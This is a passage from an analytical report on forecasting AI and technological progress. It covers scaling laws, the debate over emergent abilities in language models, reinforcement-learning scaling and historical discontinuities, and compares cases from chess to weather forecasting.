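Machine learning changed the method in 2023. GraphCast, from Google DeepMind, learned from about four decades of past weather how the atmosphere changes over six hours, and it forecasts further ahead by repeating that step. Rémi Lam and colleagues (2023) found that it beat ECMWF's main forecast on 90% of 1,380 measures and produced a ten-day forecast in under a minute on a single chip. ECMWF began running its own machine-learned model alongside the physics-based one in February 2025. Because these forecasts take so little computing, forecasters can run many from slightly different starting points to estimate the probabilities people need for decisions.

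The improvement in forecasts of hurricanes and other tropical cyclones looks like a discontinuity. Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that its model predicted a storm's position five days ahead about as accurately as ECMWF's physics-based ensemble did three and a half days ahead. A gain of a day and a half would take 15 years at the general rate of a day per decade. However, storm forecasts may have been improving at a different pace, and a storm's track is only one part of its forecast.

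The new models still depend on the old method. Their training data come largely from reconstructions of past weather that combine observations with a physics-based model, and they usually take their starting estimate from the same kind of system. Rare events are also a concern. When Y. Qiang Sun and colleagues (2025) removed all the strongest tropical cyclones from one model's training data, the model consistently underestimated storms of that strength. It did better on strong storms in one ocean when its training data included strong storms from another.

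### Three kinds of disappointment

People often call a technology a failure when a promised change doesn't arrive, but this can mean at least three different things.

Sometimes the metric itself stops improving, as the error rate for recognizing conversational speech did for most of the 2000s. Forecasters then can't use the old trend to estimate when the threshold will be reached, and have to judge whether a different method is likely to restart progress.

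In other cases the metric keeps rising but doesn't measure what matters. The number of assertions in Cyc grew about thirtyfold after 1995, but Cyc did not start learning by itself, just as higher chess ratings did not produce general intelligence. Extrapolating the count more carefully would not have helped. Lenat needed to show that each increase in knowledge reduced the human work required for the next by a large enough factor that the work would eventually disappear.

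The threshold for driverless taxis was real but further away than the companies thought. Their metric was also flawed, so the two problems can occur together. By 2023, passengers near Phoenix had been riding for three years in cars with nobody at the wheel. This was a small version of what the companies had promised, and they could expand it city by city. After nearly 40 years of work, Cyc had no comparable small success at learning without help, even in one narrow subject. This difference was easy to miss in 2023 because both self-driving cars and Cyc had missed their deadlines by years.

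## Do language models gain new abilities suddenly as they grow?

Lenat could count Cyc's assertions, but he couldn't predict from the count what the program would be able to do. Developers of language models face a milder version of this problem. Their metric, the error a model makes in predicting text, is much more reliable, and they can often forecast it for a model they haven't built yet. But they find it much harder to forecast whether that model will be able to add numbers.

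### Scaling laws

A language model reads some text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it assigned to the token that came next. A loss of 2.2 corresponds to a typical probability of about 11%, and a loss of 2.0 to about 14%.

A scaling law is a formula for how the loss falls as developers add parameters, data or computing power. Shu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models*, recount the history. Joel Hestness and colleagues found in 2017 that errors in translation, speech and image recognition all fell along similar curves, and in 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI extended this to language models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. For a fixed amount of data, the loss of a model with N parameters is roughly

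L(N) = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α

L∞ is the loss that would remain however large the model became, and researchers fit N₀ and α to their results. If α were 0.1, making a model ten times as large would remove about a fifth of the loss above L∞, and another tenfold increase would remove about a fifth of what was left.

These laws are fitted curves, and some have needed correcting. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that Kaplan's version greatly underestimated how much data a model needs. Shu and colleagues say that theoretical understanding of scaling laws is still very limited.

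### Curves that stay flat and then rise

Loss has followed such curves over a more than ten-millionfold range, but performance on particular tasks sometimes doesn't. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), adapting a definition from Steinhardt, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. The paper showed eight tasks, across five families of models, on which performance stayed near chance until models reached a certain size and then rose well above chance.

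On one arithmetic test, GPT-3 models scored close to zero below 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models did so below 68 billion. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, models with up to about 10 billion parameters did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better. Some techniques also worked only in large models. Asking a model to write out its reasoning before answering a maths problem began to help at around 100 billion parameters.

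These sizes are not fixed. DeepMind's Chinchilla did well on MMLU with a quarter of the parameters of its predecessor, Gopher, and a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA later beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on the same test, thanks to more training text and better filtering. Wei and colleagues anticipated that better data could move a threshold to smaller models.

The most awkward case for a forecaster in "Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" is a test of whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Given a single example, GPT-3 and Chinchilla did no better than chance at any size, and GPT-3's developers suspected that the network's design was the cause. Google's PaLM later beat chance with 540 billion parameters, without a redesign to address this. The next smaller PaLM had 62 billion parameters, so nobody could tell whether performance rose abruptly or just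 steeply between the two sizes.

### The measurement objection

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many apparent jumps in ability result from how answers are scored. If an answer counts as correct only when every token is right, a model's chance of success is about p^L, where p is its accuracy per token and L is the number of tokens. A smooth rise in p can then produce what looks like a sudden jump in the score.

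The GPT-3 results for three-digit addition show how much difference this makes. If every answer has three digits and the errors are independent, the accuracy per digit is the cube root of the score:

| Parameters | Answers exactly right | Implied accuracy per digit |
|---|---|---|
| 6 billion | 1% | 22% |
| 13 billion | 8% | 43% |
| 175 billion | 80% | 93% |

The score for exact answers rises by about 6 points per doubling in size between the first two models and 19 points between the last two, so progress seems to speed up. The implied accuracy per digit rises by 19 points per doubling and then by 13, so by that measure progress is slowing. The assumptions are only roughly true, since some sums have four digits and a forgotten carry can cause more than one error. The last column is also calculated from the formula, so it can't be used as evidence that the formula is right.

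Schaeffer and colleagues collected answers from four GPT-3 models on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted exact answers, accuracy on the longer problems showed the familiar jump. When they rescored the same answers by the number of tokens someone would have to change, add or delete to correct them, the improvement became smooth. With more test questions, even the smallest model got more answers exactly right than chance would explain. Small tests easily miss this, because a model that gets one answer in 500 right will score zero on a 100-question test about four times in five.

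The team also looked at BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Over 92% of the emergent abilities that people had identified there appeared under two of its 39 metrics. One requires an exact match, and the other gives full marks on a multiple-choice question if the option the model rated most probable is correct, and nothing otherwise. That percentage is weaker evidence than it sounds, because if most of the tests use those two metrics, they would account for most of the jumps whatever the cause. Stronger evidence comes from LaMDA, whose jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared when the team switched to the Brier score, which takes into account the probability the model gave to each option.

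Finally, they created jumps on purpose in networks that work with images. One set of networks compressed and reconstructed photographs, and the error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When the team instead counted the images whose error was below a chosen cutoff, the ability seemed to appear suddenly in larger networks. The team got a similar effect with handwritten characters by giving credit only when a network classified several in a row correctly. These experiments show that a metric can create a jump where the improvement is smooth, but not that it did so in any particular language model.

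The paper says that language models may still have emergent abilities. Schaeffer made a stronger claim in an article by Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, where he said the effect "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". The evidence supports the paper's more cautious claim.

### What the objection leaves standing

A bookkeeper can't use a total with even one wrong digit. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) argue in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* that the outcomes people care about in practical and policy decisions are often all or nothing in this way. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that there was no discontinuity in the arithmetic results, and accuracy per digit is a smooth metric, but getting the whole sum right is still a threshold.

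A smooth metric can help predict such a threshold. Someone who had seen only the two smaller GPT-3 models could have extended the accuracy per digit in a straight line and expected nearly perfect addition at about 100 billion parameters. That forecast is too optimistic, since the real model got 80% at 175 billion, but extending the exact scores in the same way gives only just over 30%. It is hard to know in advance which smooth metric to use. Wei and colleagues had already found that loss on six BIG-bench tasks improved while the scores stayed near chance, but they couldn't predict from this at what size the scores would start to rise.

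Some changes also remain sudden under a different metric. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and tested them repeatedly during training. When they plotted the scores against loss, the scores for all three sizes fell on the same curve. On eight of 12 tests, scores improved from the start. On the other four (MMLU, the Chinese exam test C-Eval, and school maths problems in English and Chinese), scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2.

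The team repeated the analysis for MMLU and C-Eval using a continuous metric, the probability the model assigned to the right answer, and still found the threshold. Snell and colleagues found the same on MMLU and on a test of common sense.

Du and colleagues also found a weakness in the Brier score, where lower is better. On four-option questions, a model whose accuracy is no better than chance averages 1.5 if it puts all its confidence in one option, and 0.75 if it gives each option 25%. The score can therefore halve just because the model becomes less confident. A smooth Brier curve, such as LaMDA's, is not enough to show that smaller models were already learning the task.

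These studies found a bend in the curve at a loss of 2.2, below which scores climbed gradually. That number applies only to one team's training text, because losses on different texts aren't comparable. A forecaster therefore can't use another company's loss to predict which exams its model will pass.

### Predicting an ability before it appears

Once some models have begun to improve on a test, researchers can predict the scores of later models well, as OpenAI did for GPT-4 across a thousandfold increase in computing power. Before any model improves, researchers have only chance-level scores to extrapolate from.

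Snell and colleagues found a way to get more information from models that still fail. Fine-tuning a model, which means training it further on examples of one task, makes the ability appear in a weaker model than it otherwise would, and more examples make it appear earlier still. The team took versions of a 3-billion-parameter model saved at different stages of training and fine-tuned them on different amounts of data. They then fitted a curve for the loss E at which the ability appears after D examples:

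E(D) = k(log D)^a + C

They extended the curve down to the few examples in an ordinary prompt to predict the loss at which models without fine-tuning would gain the ability. They checked the prediction against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. On all four tests, it was within 0.1 of the actual loss.

The researchers tested how early they could have made the prediction by repeating it without their best saved versions. The method worked with models that had used 4.3 times less computing power than the first successful one on MMLU, 3.9 times less on the school maths problems, 2.3 times less on a grammar test and 1.9 times less on the common-sense test. If developers quadrupled their computing power every year, they would get about a year's warning at best and less than six months at worst.

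Small errors in the predicted loss also matter a lot. On APPS, a set of hard programming problems, Meta's LLaMA 2 solved almost none of them at any size. The method predicted that the ability would appear at a loss just 0.15 lower than that of the largest version, with 70 billion parameters. According to LLaMA 2's scaling law, reaching that loss would take about 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 to 500 billion. The team had no model of that size to test the prediction on.

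The four main tests were easier to predict than a new ability would be, because larger models had already passed them and the team knew there was a threshold to find. The method also needs training examples of the task, so it can't be used to predict an ability that nobody has thought to test. Snell and colleagues expect the method to work less well for agents, which have to combine many skills.

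### Changes inside the network

Test scores can't show whether anything inside a network has changed abruptly, so some researchers examine the network itself. Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023) studied grokking, the delayed success on new examples that Steinhardt described, by analysing a small network that had learned to add numbers as if on a clock with 113 hours. The network used trigonometric functions to turn addition into rotation around a circle. This mechanism developed gradually while the score on new examples stayed low. The score jumped later, as the network lost the answers it had memorised.

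Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) found a more abrupt change in ordinary language models. An *induction head* is a component that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and makes the model more likely to predict whatever followed it. If a text has already mentioned "Mrs Dalloway", for example, an induction head makes "Dalloway" a more likely prediction after the next "Mrs". These components form within a short period early in training, when the models also become much better at using earlier text to predict what comes next and the loss curve shows a small bump. One-layer models, which can't form induction heads in the usual way, don't show this change.

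In *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, Hong and Hong (2025) looked for an abrupt change in a far smaller model, which had 3.6 million parameters and learned to write Shakespeare one letter at a time. They counted correct and incorrect words and tracked word length and variety. Early in training, these statistics changed together as the output turned from fragments into recognisable words, but the loss curve showed nothing unusual. They interpret this as a real reorganisation of the model. But a word is correct only if all its letters are, so a smooth gain in accuracy per letter could produce some of the same effect. They would need to look inside the network, as Nanda and Olsson did, to rule that out.

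All these changes happen during the training of one model, whereas the dispute about emergent abilities is mostly about models of different sizes. The results of Du and colleagues suggest how the two could be connected. If a mechanism forms only when the loss is low enough, a model too small to reach that loss will never have it, but a larger one will. Comparing only the finished models would then show the ability in just the larger one. This explanation is plausible for MMLU, but the study didn't identify a mechanism that forms at a loss of 2.2.

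### What should count as emergence?

Krakauer and colleagues object that researchers use the word "emergence" too loosely in most of this literature, applying it to any surprising jump in a score or any ability that nobody explicitly trained. They think "learning" or "compression" would describe most of these cases well enough. They would reserve "emergence" for cases where a model succeeds at a task by using a new, simpler internal description that it has formed. A pocket calculator is highly capable, but its abilities aren't emergent by this definition because engineers designed its methods.

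The curves in Wei and colleagues show only performance, so by this standard they are not evidence of emergence, however sharply they rise. Nanda's clock network comes much closer to meeting it, because the researchers identified the compact method the network had learned.

The philosopher Vladimír Havlík argues in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) that the abilities are genuinely emergent because they arise from the cooperation of many simple parts, as in physics or biology, and that arguments about metrics miss this. In *Emergence* (2025), the physicist Ross McKenzie defines emergence more broadly, as a system having a property that its parts don't have. In his view, nobody has established that an emergent property must also be sudden or unpredictable.

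Havlík and McKenzie may be using the word correctly, but their definition doesn't help a forecaster much. Nearly everything a language model does is a property of the whole network, including abilities that improved smoothly and that everyone expected. The stricter definition is more useful because researchers can look for an internal mechanism before a test score changes.

### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

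Developers now also rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training makes its successful answers more likely. Scaling laws for predicting text don't cover this stage. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, looked for an equivalent, using more than 400,000 hours of computing on individual chips. They found that the share of problems solved, R, follows an S-shaped curve as computing power C increases:

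R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting score, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the amount of computing needed to reach half the total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. The team fitted the curve to the first 50,000 chip-hours of a long run, and it closely predicted the results up to 100,000. For a larger model, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 chip-hours remained accurate through 45,000.

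It is hard to estimate the ceiling of such a curve from its beginning. Suppose B is 1, and one method can gain at most 40 points and reaches half of that after 100 units of computing, while another can gain 80 and reaches half after 200. After 10 units, they have gained 3.6 and 3.8 points, too small a difference to notice. After 1,000 units, they have gained 36 and 67. Khatri and colleagues left the earliest part of each run out of their fits because the fits were more stable without it, and they found that methods that look better with a little computing can be worse with a lot.

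The ceiling also depends on the training method and isn't a limit of reinforcement learning in general. When the team used more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer, the ceiling rose from 52% to 61%. The test problems came from the same collection as the training problems, and the score was an average over 1,000 test problems. An average can rise smoothly even if the model learns to solve each kind of problem suddenly.

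Similar methods can use results from models of one size to predict results at another. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) used fits to models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters to estimate how efficiently a 72-billion-parameter model would learn mathematics. Larger models learned more efficiently, but the advantage began to level off. At first, the 32-billion-parameter model did better than the 72-billion-parameter model with the same computing power.

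It is harder to tell whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or makes it use old ones more often. One test is to give the model many attempts at a problem before that training. If it solves the problem once in 1,000 attempts on average, a single attempt will almost always fail and make the ability seem absent. With 1,024 attempts, the model has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

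Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, applied this test to models before and after training on mathematics. Most often, training improved the score on single attempts but reduced the share of problems the model could solve in 1,024 attempts. Alibaba's Qwen model rarely succeeded at a task called BoxNet before training, but afterward its score on single attempts rose from 3.8% to 9.9%, and the share of problems it could solve in 1,024 attempts rose from 34% to 51%.

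They also compared the strategies in the models' written reasoning. After training, Qwen used an average of 2.7 strategies per question, down from 3.2. But 12.7% of its answers used a strategy that had not appeared in any of the original model's 16 answers to the same question. Some of these strategies were probably rare rather than new, because a strategy that the model uses in 5% of its answers has a 44% chance of not appearing in a sample of 16. Cheng and colleagues show mathematically that changing how often a model uses its existing strategies can by itself widen or narrow the range of problems it can solve.

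The reliability of the forecasts of later performance varied with the training data and the subject. Training on mathematics consistently improved performance in mathematics, but on many other tasks the same data made either Qwen or Google's Gemma better and the other worse. A good forecast for the subject a developer is training on therefore doesn't extend to the model's other abilities.

Models can also improve by reasoning for longer on each problem, and *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) gives a yardstick for the gain. Suppose two copies of an agent make independent attempts at an open-ended task, and each keeps its best result. If one makes ten times as many attempts as the other, its best result will win ten times out of 11, which is an advantage of exactly 400 Elo points, whatever the task. An agent that gains less than 400 points from reasoning ten times as long would therefore do better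 to start afresh repeatedly, as long as it can tell which result is best. The yardstick shows when longer reasoning is becoming less useful, but not what the agent will be able to do with ten times more.

### Which jumps can forecasters see coming?

The jumps in long arithmetic come mostly from how researchers measure performance. A forecaster who used enough test questions and gave credit for partly correct answers could have seen the improvement early and roughly estimated when whole answers would become reliable. Reaching that reliability still mattered to anyone who needed the right total.

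The exam results are better evidence of a real change with scale, because two separate teams still found the threshold when they used a continuous metric. The change was from no progress to steady progress, though, not a leap to competence. Researchers used fine-tuning to anticipate it across a two- to fourfold increase in computing power, on tests they had chosen in advance. Induction heads are the clearest case of an abrupt internal change, but researchers discovered them by studying models that already had them, and have not shown that they can predict the next such mechanism.

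Forecasts for reinforcement learning are good over a similarly short range if training is well under way and the method and type of problem stay the same. They would not have included the gain from more precise arithmetic, because that changed the method. If no current model shows an ability, even after fine-tuning or a thousand attempts, none of these techniques predicts when it will appear.

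## What distinguished the cases?

When no model yet shows any sign of an ability, a forecaster has little evidence except history. The widest survey of abrupt progress is *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) by AI Impacts, the group behind several of the chess estimates. It covers 38 trends in 21 case studies, from the height of buildings to the speed of Atlantic crossings.

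### How often does progress jump?

The researchers measured each jump as the number of years the gain would have taken at the earlier rate, minus the number it actually took. Suppose a record stood at 600 five years ago, had been rising by 2 a year, and now reaches 800. The gain of 200 would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the jump is 95 years. If a record doesn't change for a century and then makes all the progress expected in that century at once, the jump is zero.

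Of the 38 trends, 20 contained at least one jump of more than ten years, and 15 contained one of more than a hundred. Many of these trends were so noisy or had so few data points that nobody could have said what to expect next. The researchers therefore also judged whether each jump clearly broke with an established trend, and only ten events produced a jump of more than a hundred years that did.

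One of the ten cases, all described in Grace (2020), is the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919. Ocean liners had been getting gradually faster for about 80 years when Alcock and Brown crossed in 16 hours in a converted bomber, around four times as fast as the record liner. AI Impacts puts the jump at 351 years of progress at the previous rate, although aeroplanes had not suddenly become faster. The Wright brothers' aircraft of 1903 flew at about 30 miles an hour, and if it could have crossed the ocean at that speed, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. But an aeroplane needed a range of about 1,600 miles to compete, and by the time one had it, aeroplanes had been getting faster for 16 years, so those gains entered the record all at once. Two fairly smooth trends, in range and speed, together produced a discontinuity. Grace argues that anyone watching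 rockets improve could have foreseen a similar jump when missiles became able to cross oceans.

Nuclear weapons are a different kind of case. Over about a thousand years, explosives had improved from roughly half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to twice its power. The first nuclear weapons, in 1945, were around 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, a jump equal to some 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. They released a form of energy that physicists had only recently discovered, and the project that built them cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. But they were not clearly a cheaper way to produce an explosion, so a forecaster who tracked cost might have seen no jump.

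These figures don't show how often technologies jump in general. AI Impacts (2019) explains that the group started from about 90 suggestions of possible jumps, some of which it found by searching the web for abrupt-looking graphs. A large, clear jump occurred in 32% of the trends it studied, and that is best treated as a loose upper bound for other technologies. (It is loose partly because the researchers studied some trends only for short periods and may have missed jumps outside them.)

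In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, Nuño Sempere tried to avoid this bias by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list that nobody had chosen for their jumps. He judged, mostly from their Wikipedia entries, that 12 had shown a big discontinuity, and guessed that a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which gives 8% of the list. This is one person's quick estimate, but 8% may be more than AI Impacts once expected. Its *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018) called the base rate "extremely low", and Grace wrote in 2020 that jumps had turned out to be more common than she had thought, though still not that common.

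How often jumps occur also depends on the metric. They were most common in metrics of a single product feature, such as the size of a ship, which an ambitious engineer can push to an extreme. These 16 metrics averaged 4.6 jumps each, and the other 22 averaged 0.7. Six metrics measured how well a product did its main job. Only two of those showed any jump, and none showed a jump equal to more than a century of progress. Chess ratings and word error rates look more like these six than like ship size.

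Only two of the 38 trends, chess and ImageNet, came from AI, and neither contained a jump of ten years. ImageNet was a contest in which programs named the objects in photographs, and a neural network called AlexNet won it in 2012. In *Performance trends in AI*, srconstantin (2017) sees a discontinuity that year on an otherwise roughly straight line, while AI Impacts puts AlexNet only a few years ahead of the trend. The two findings are compatible, but the contest was two years old, which is a very short record to measure a jump against.

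A commenter on Sempere's essay thought such studies almost useless, and asked whether progress in large ships was continuous from the Aztecs' perspective. That objection is fair if the question is whether people will be surprised. The surveys address the narrower question of how far to trust a trend line.

### How long did AI take to cross the human range?

Even without a jump in performance, a system could go from beginner to expert quickly if people's abilities lie close together on the metric. AI Impacts has estimated how long AI took to cover that range in several tasks besides chess.

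| Task | From beginner to about the best human level | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 to 2006 | about 49 |
| Draughts | about 1956 to 1994 | about 38 |
| Go | before 1987 to 2017 | more than 30 |
| StarCraft, a video game | 1998 to 2018 | about 20 |
| ImageNet | 2012 to 2015 | 3 |

Some of the end dates are earlier than the evidence supports. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* uses a match in which the program Chinook drew six games with the world champion, who then withdrew because he had cancer. *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020) uses a win by DeepMind's AlphaStar over one strong professional. By the following autumn, AlphaStar could beat 99.8% of players, according to Fortune's *Artificial intelligence can now beat nearly everyone at video game StarCraft 2* (2019), but that doesn't establish that it could beat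 the very best.

The date for Go is firmer. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, notes that DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player in May 2017, and that by October a new version was winning 89 games out of 100 against the May version. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, quote an astrophysicist who said in 1997, 20 years before AlphaGo's victory, that such a win might take a hundred years or longer.

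AI crossed the human range on ImageNet quickly, largely because the range was narrow. In AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), five people without special training got a median of 81% right. The better of two trained annotators got about 95%. To cross that range, a program had to cut its errors by a factor of less than four, whereas a chess program had to gain some 2,000 rating points. The best possible human score on ImageNet is unknown, because nobody makes a career of it as people do of chess.

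Programs that start close to expert level can still take a long time to reach it. Johnson's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* looks at programs that check photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes. A program from 1996 caught 88% of cases and correctly cleared 84% of healthy eyes, while specialists averaged 82% and 95%. Later programs improved one figure but worsened the other, and none matched specialists on both until Google's did in 2016. Johnson calls this about ten years, but 1996 to 2016 is 20 years.

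Language models have crossed part of the range much faster. General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI capabilities to human expertise on the Rosetta Stone* uses technical and scientific tests to place people and models on one scale of difficulty. The best models passed average people in late 2022, skilled generalists in early 2024 and experts in the subject in 2025. The human data is sparse, with two to four scores for most groups. When the Lab added tests of common sense, average people ranked above the experts, because the experts had mostly taken hard science tests and the average people had mostly taken easy ones. The dates therefore apply only to technical questions with definite answers.

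### Seven cases side by side

| Case | Metric | Threshold | Trend | Change of method | What changed in the world | What forecasters expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Elo rating | Beating the best human player | Smooth up to the crossing | Only afterwards | Anyone could own a program stronger than the champion | In 1957, a computer champion within ten years; it took 40 |
| Speech | Word error rate | Matching paid transcribers on telephone calls | Fast, then flat, then fast | Yes | Transcripts became cheap | In 1969, no prospect; in the early 1990s, success within years |
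| Translation | BLEU, then human ratings | Needing no human check | Uneven, with a jump in 2016 | Yes, twice | Hundreds of millions could read foreign pages; some translators lost work | In 1960, never |
| Proteins | GDT_TS | Rivalling experiments | Flat, then steep, with a jump in 2020 | Yes | Biologists got 200 million predicted structures | In 2018, a score of 85 by 2022; it came in 2020 |
| Cyc | Number of assertions | Learning by reading | Rising | No | A few companies used it | In 1985, about ten years; it never happened |
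| Driving | Miles between interventions | Serving a city with nobody at the wheel | Rising, then erratic | Unclear from public figures | Driverless taxis opened in 14 cities | Between 2017 and 2021; it came later and in fewer places |
| Weather | Days of useful forecast | A different one for each decision | Smooth, about a day per decade | Not until 2023 | People could plan further ahead | In 1955, control of the weather within decades |

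Translation has reached its threshold only for some texts, such as shop listings, where a mistake does little harm.

Smooth progress doesn't distinguish the successes from the disappointments. Computer chess ratings rose smoothly to a famous threshold. Weather forecasts also improved smoothly, but they had no such threshold. Speech recognition, by contrast, stalled for years and then matched professional transcribers.

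### Five explanations

It is easy to fit an explanation to a known outcome, so a similar list published in advance is useful evidence. In December 2017, a year before AlphaFold's first results, *What can machine learning do?* (Brynjolfsson and Mitchell, 2017) named eight features that make a task suitable for machine learning, including large sets of examples, clear feedback and a tolerance for error. Protein structure prediction has most of these features, and machine learning later succeeded at it.

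Another item on Brynjolfsson and Mitchell's list has held up poorly. They expected machine learning to struggle with long chains of reasoning that draw on background knowledge. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) counts competition mathematics and software engineering among the areas where models passed expert baselines between 2023 and 2026. Brynjolfsson and Mitchell had warned, however, that their list applied to the dominant methods of the time.

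The next table applies five such explanations to the seven cases. A closed task has a definite right answer and either fixed rules or a limited range of inputs.

| Case | Metric measured what users wanted | Threshold fixed from outside | Closed task | Occasional errors tolerable | Plentiful data or automatic feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Speech | Partly | Partly | No | Depends on the use | Yes |
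| Translation | No | Partly | No | Depends on the use | Yes |
| Proteins | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes |
| Cyc | No | No | No | Mostly | No |
| Driving | No | Yes | No | No | For ordinary driving |
| Weather | Mostly | Yes, by each user's costs | Mostly | Yes | Yes |

**Did the metric measure what users wanted?** This explains much about Cyc and driving, whose metrics were poor guides to how close the goal was. It doesn't explain translation, which became useful to an enormous number of people even though BLEU could give a high score to a sentence that had lost its meaning. Engineers could read the output and see that it was improving, so a bad metric is a bigger problem for forecasting the technology than for developing it.

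**Was the threshold fixed from outside?** The chess champion's rating and the accuracy of laboratory experiments didn't depend on what programmers hoped for. Lenat chose Cyc's break-even point himself and changed it within four years. For speech and translation, the human standard varied with whom researchers hired. But an outside threshold is of little help to a forecaster when the distance to it is expensive to measure. Driving had as firm a threshold as any case in the table, the death rate of human drivers, and companies still missed their dates by years.

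**Was the task closed?** Steady progress seems more likely to produce a change in kind when the task is closed, as with chess and proteins, than when it is open, as with Cyc and driving. Recent results are consistent with this. Margondai and colleagues describe the tasks on which models overtook experts as bounded and well specified. *EuroExec* (2026) tested six leading models on 413 complex questions about business decisions in Europe. The best models solved about half of them, although an answer needed to meet only 60% of a checklist, while human experts solved more than 90%. Translation again fits worst. It is an open task because people write about everything, a point central to Bar-Hillel's argument against machine translation. A closed task can also take a long time. Go's rules are as definite as those of chess, but programs needed 20 more years to beat its best player.

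**Could users tolerate occasional errors?** Error tolerance explains well the order in which applications became practical. Machine translation served casual readers long before hospitals could rely on it, and speech recognition worked first in telephone services that could ask callers to repeat themselves. Chess programs could make a weak move and still win if their opponents made worse ones. The intolerance of errors in driving explains much of the delay in self-driving cars. But error tolerance doesn't explain why Cyc didn't learn to read, since a silly inference in Lenat's laboratory did no harm and his staff could correct it.

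**Was there plentiful data or automatic feedback?** Only Cyc clearly lacked both. Chess programmers could test a change by playing thousands of games, and translation systems could learn from millions of human-translated sentences. Developers of driverless cars had plenty of data from ordinary driving but few examples of rare events. Weather is the hardest case for this explanation. Forecasters can check every prediction within days and have decades of records, yet progress was slow because small errors grow so quickly. Speech recognition also had abundant recordings during its stall, but no method that could make good use of more.

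Closed tasks and automatic feedback usually go together, which makes it hard to tell which one matters. In *EuroExec*, neither comparison with a model answer nor scoring by other AI models was a good substitute for human judgement, so developers would find it hard to train on such questions automatically. Translation and Cyc both dealt with open-ended subjects, but translation had examples to learn from and Cyc did not. This single pair of cases is weak evidence that data and feedback matter more than whether a task is closed.

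None of the five explanations is much help in predicting timing. Chess and proteins have nearly identical rows, but the best-known chess forecast was 30 years too early and AlQuraishi's protein forecast was two years too late.

### Scaling alone, or a change of method?

Thompson and colleagues compared performance with computing power in several fields. The last column of the table shows how much of the variation in performance is associated with variation in computing power.

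| Field | Gain with ten times the computing power | Variation that computing power accounts for |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points | 88% |
| Go | 246 Elo points | 49% |
| Proteins | 6.7 points of GDT_TS | 87% |
| Weather | a third of a degree Fahrenheit off the error in three-day forecasts | 73% to 94%, depending on how far ahead |

In each field, computing power had to multiply repeatedly to produce steady gains. But the percentages don't show that more computing power caused most of the improvement. Software improved over the same years, so the percentages include some gains that came from better software, which contributed a great deal in chess. The figure for proteins is based on only five systems, including the first AlphaFold and AlphaFold2, and DeepMind replaced its method between those two.

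None of the seven cases clearly reached its main threshold by scaling alone. Chess came closest, since programs in 2006 still searched ahead and scored positions as they had in 1957, though programmers had greatly refined both steps. Weather forecasters also kept one basic method for seven decades while adding faster computers and better observations. Speech, translation and proteins all needed a change of method. Cyc was the closest in the table to pure scaling, since Lenat's team kept the method and added more assertions, but it failed. The clearest success for scaling is outside the table. GPT-3 could do three-digit sums, which its smaller versions mostly couldn't.

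The effect of a new method on the trend varied from case to case. In speech recognition, it restarted progress after a long stall. In translation, it produced roughly ten years' progress at once. In chess, neural networks had barely any visible effect on the ratings.

Grace noticed that the rate of progress changed sharply in 15 of AI Impacts' 38 trends, and that in 14 of these at least one such change coincided with a jump. If the pattern held, forecasters could treat a jump as a sign of faster progress to come. She called this a quick observation that needed checking, and the AI cases give it little support. The top chess rating hardly moved for five years after the 2008 jump, and protein scores had almost no room left to rise after 2020.

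### The limits of seven cases

Five features that are each either present or absent can combine in 32 ways, and seven cases can cover at most seven of those combinations. Cyc is also the only outright failure in the table, so anything peculiar to it will seem to explain failure, including that one team ran it for four decades.

The cases in this report are included because they are famous. Chess and AlphaFold became famous by crossing a threshold, and driverless cars partly by missing their deadlines. A metric that rose for 30 years without anyone promising or noticing anything would probably have been left out. AI Impacts' sample leans towards jumps, and this one leans towards well-known successes and failures, so the share of successes here can't show how often steady progress succeeds in general.

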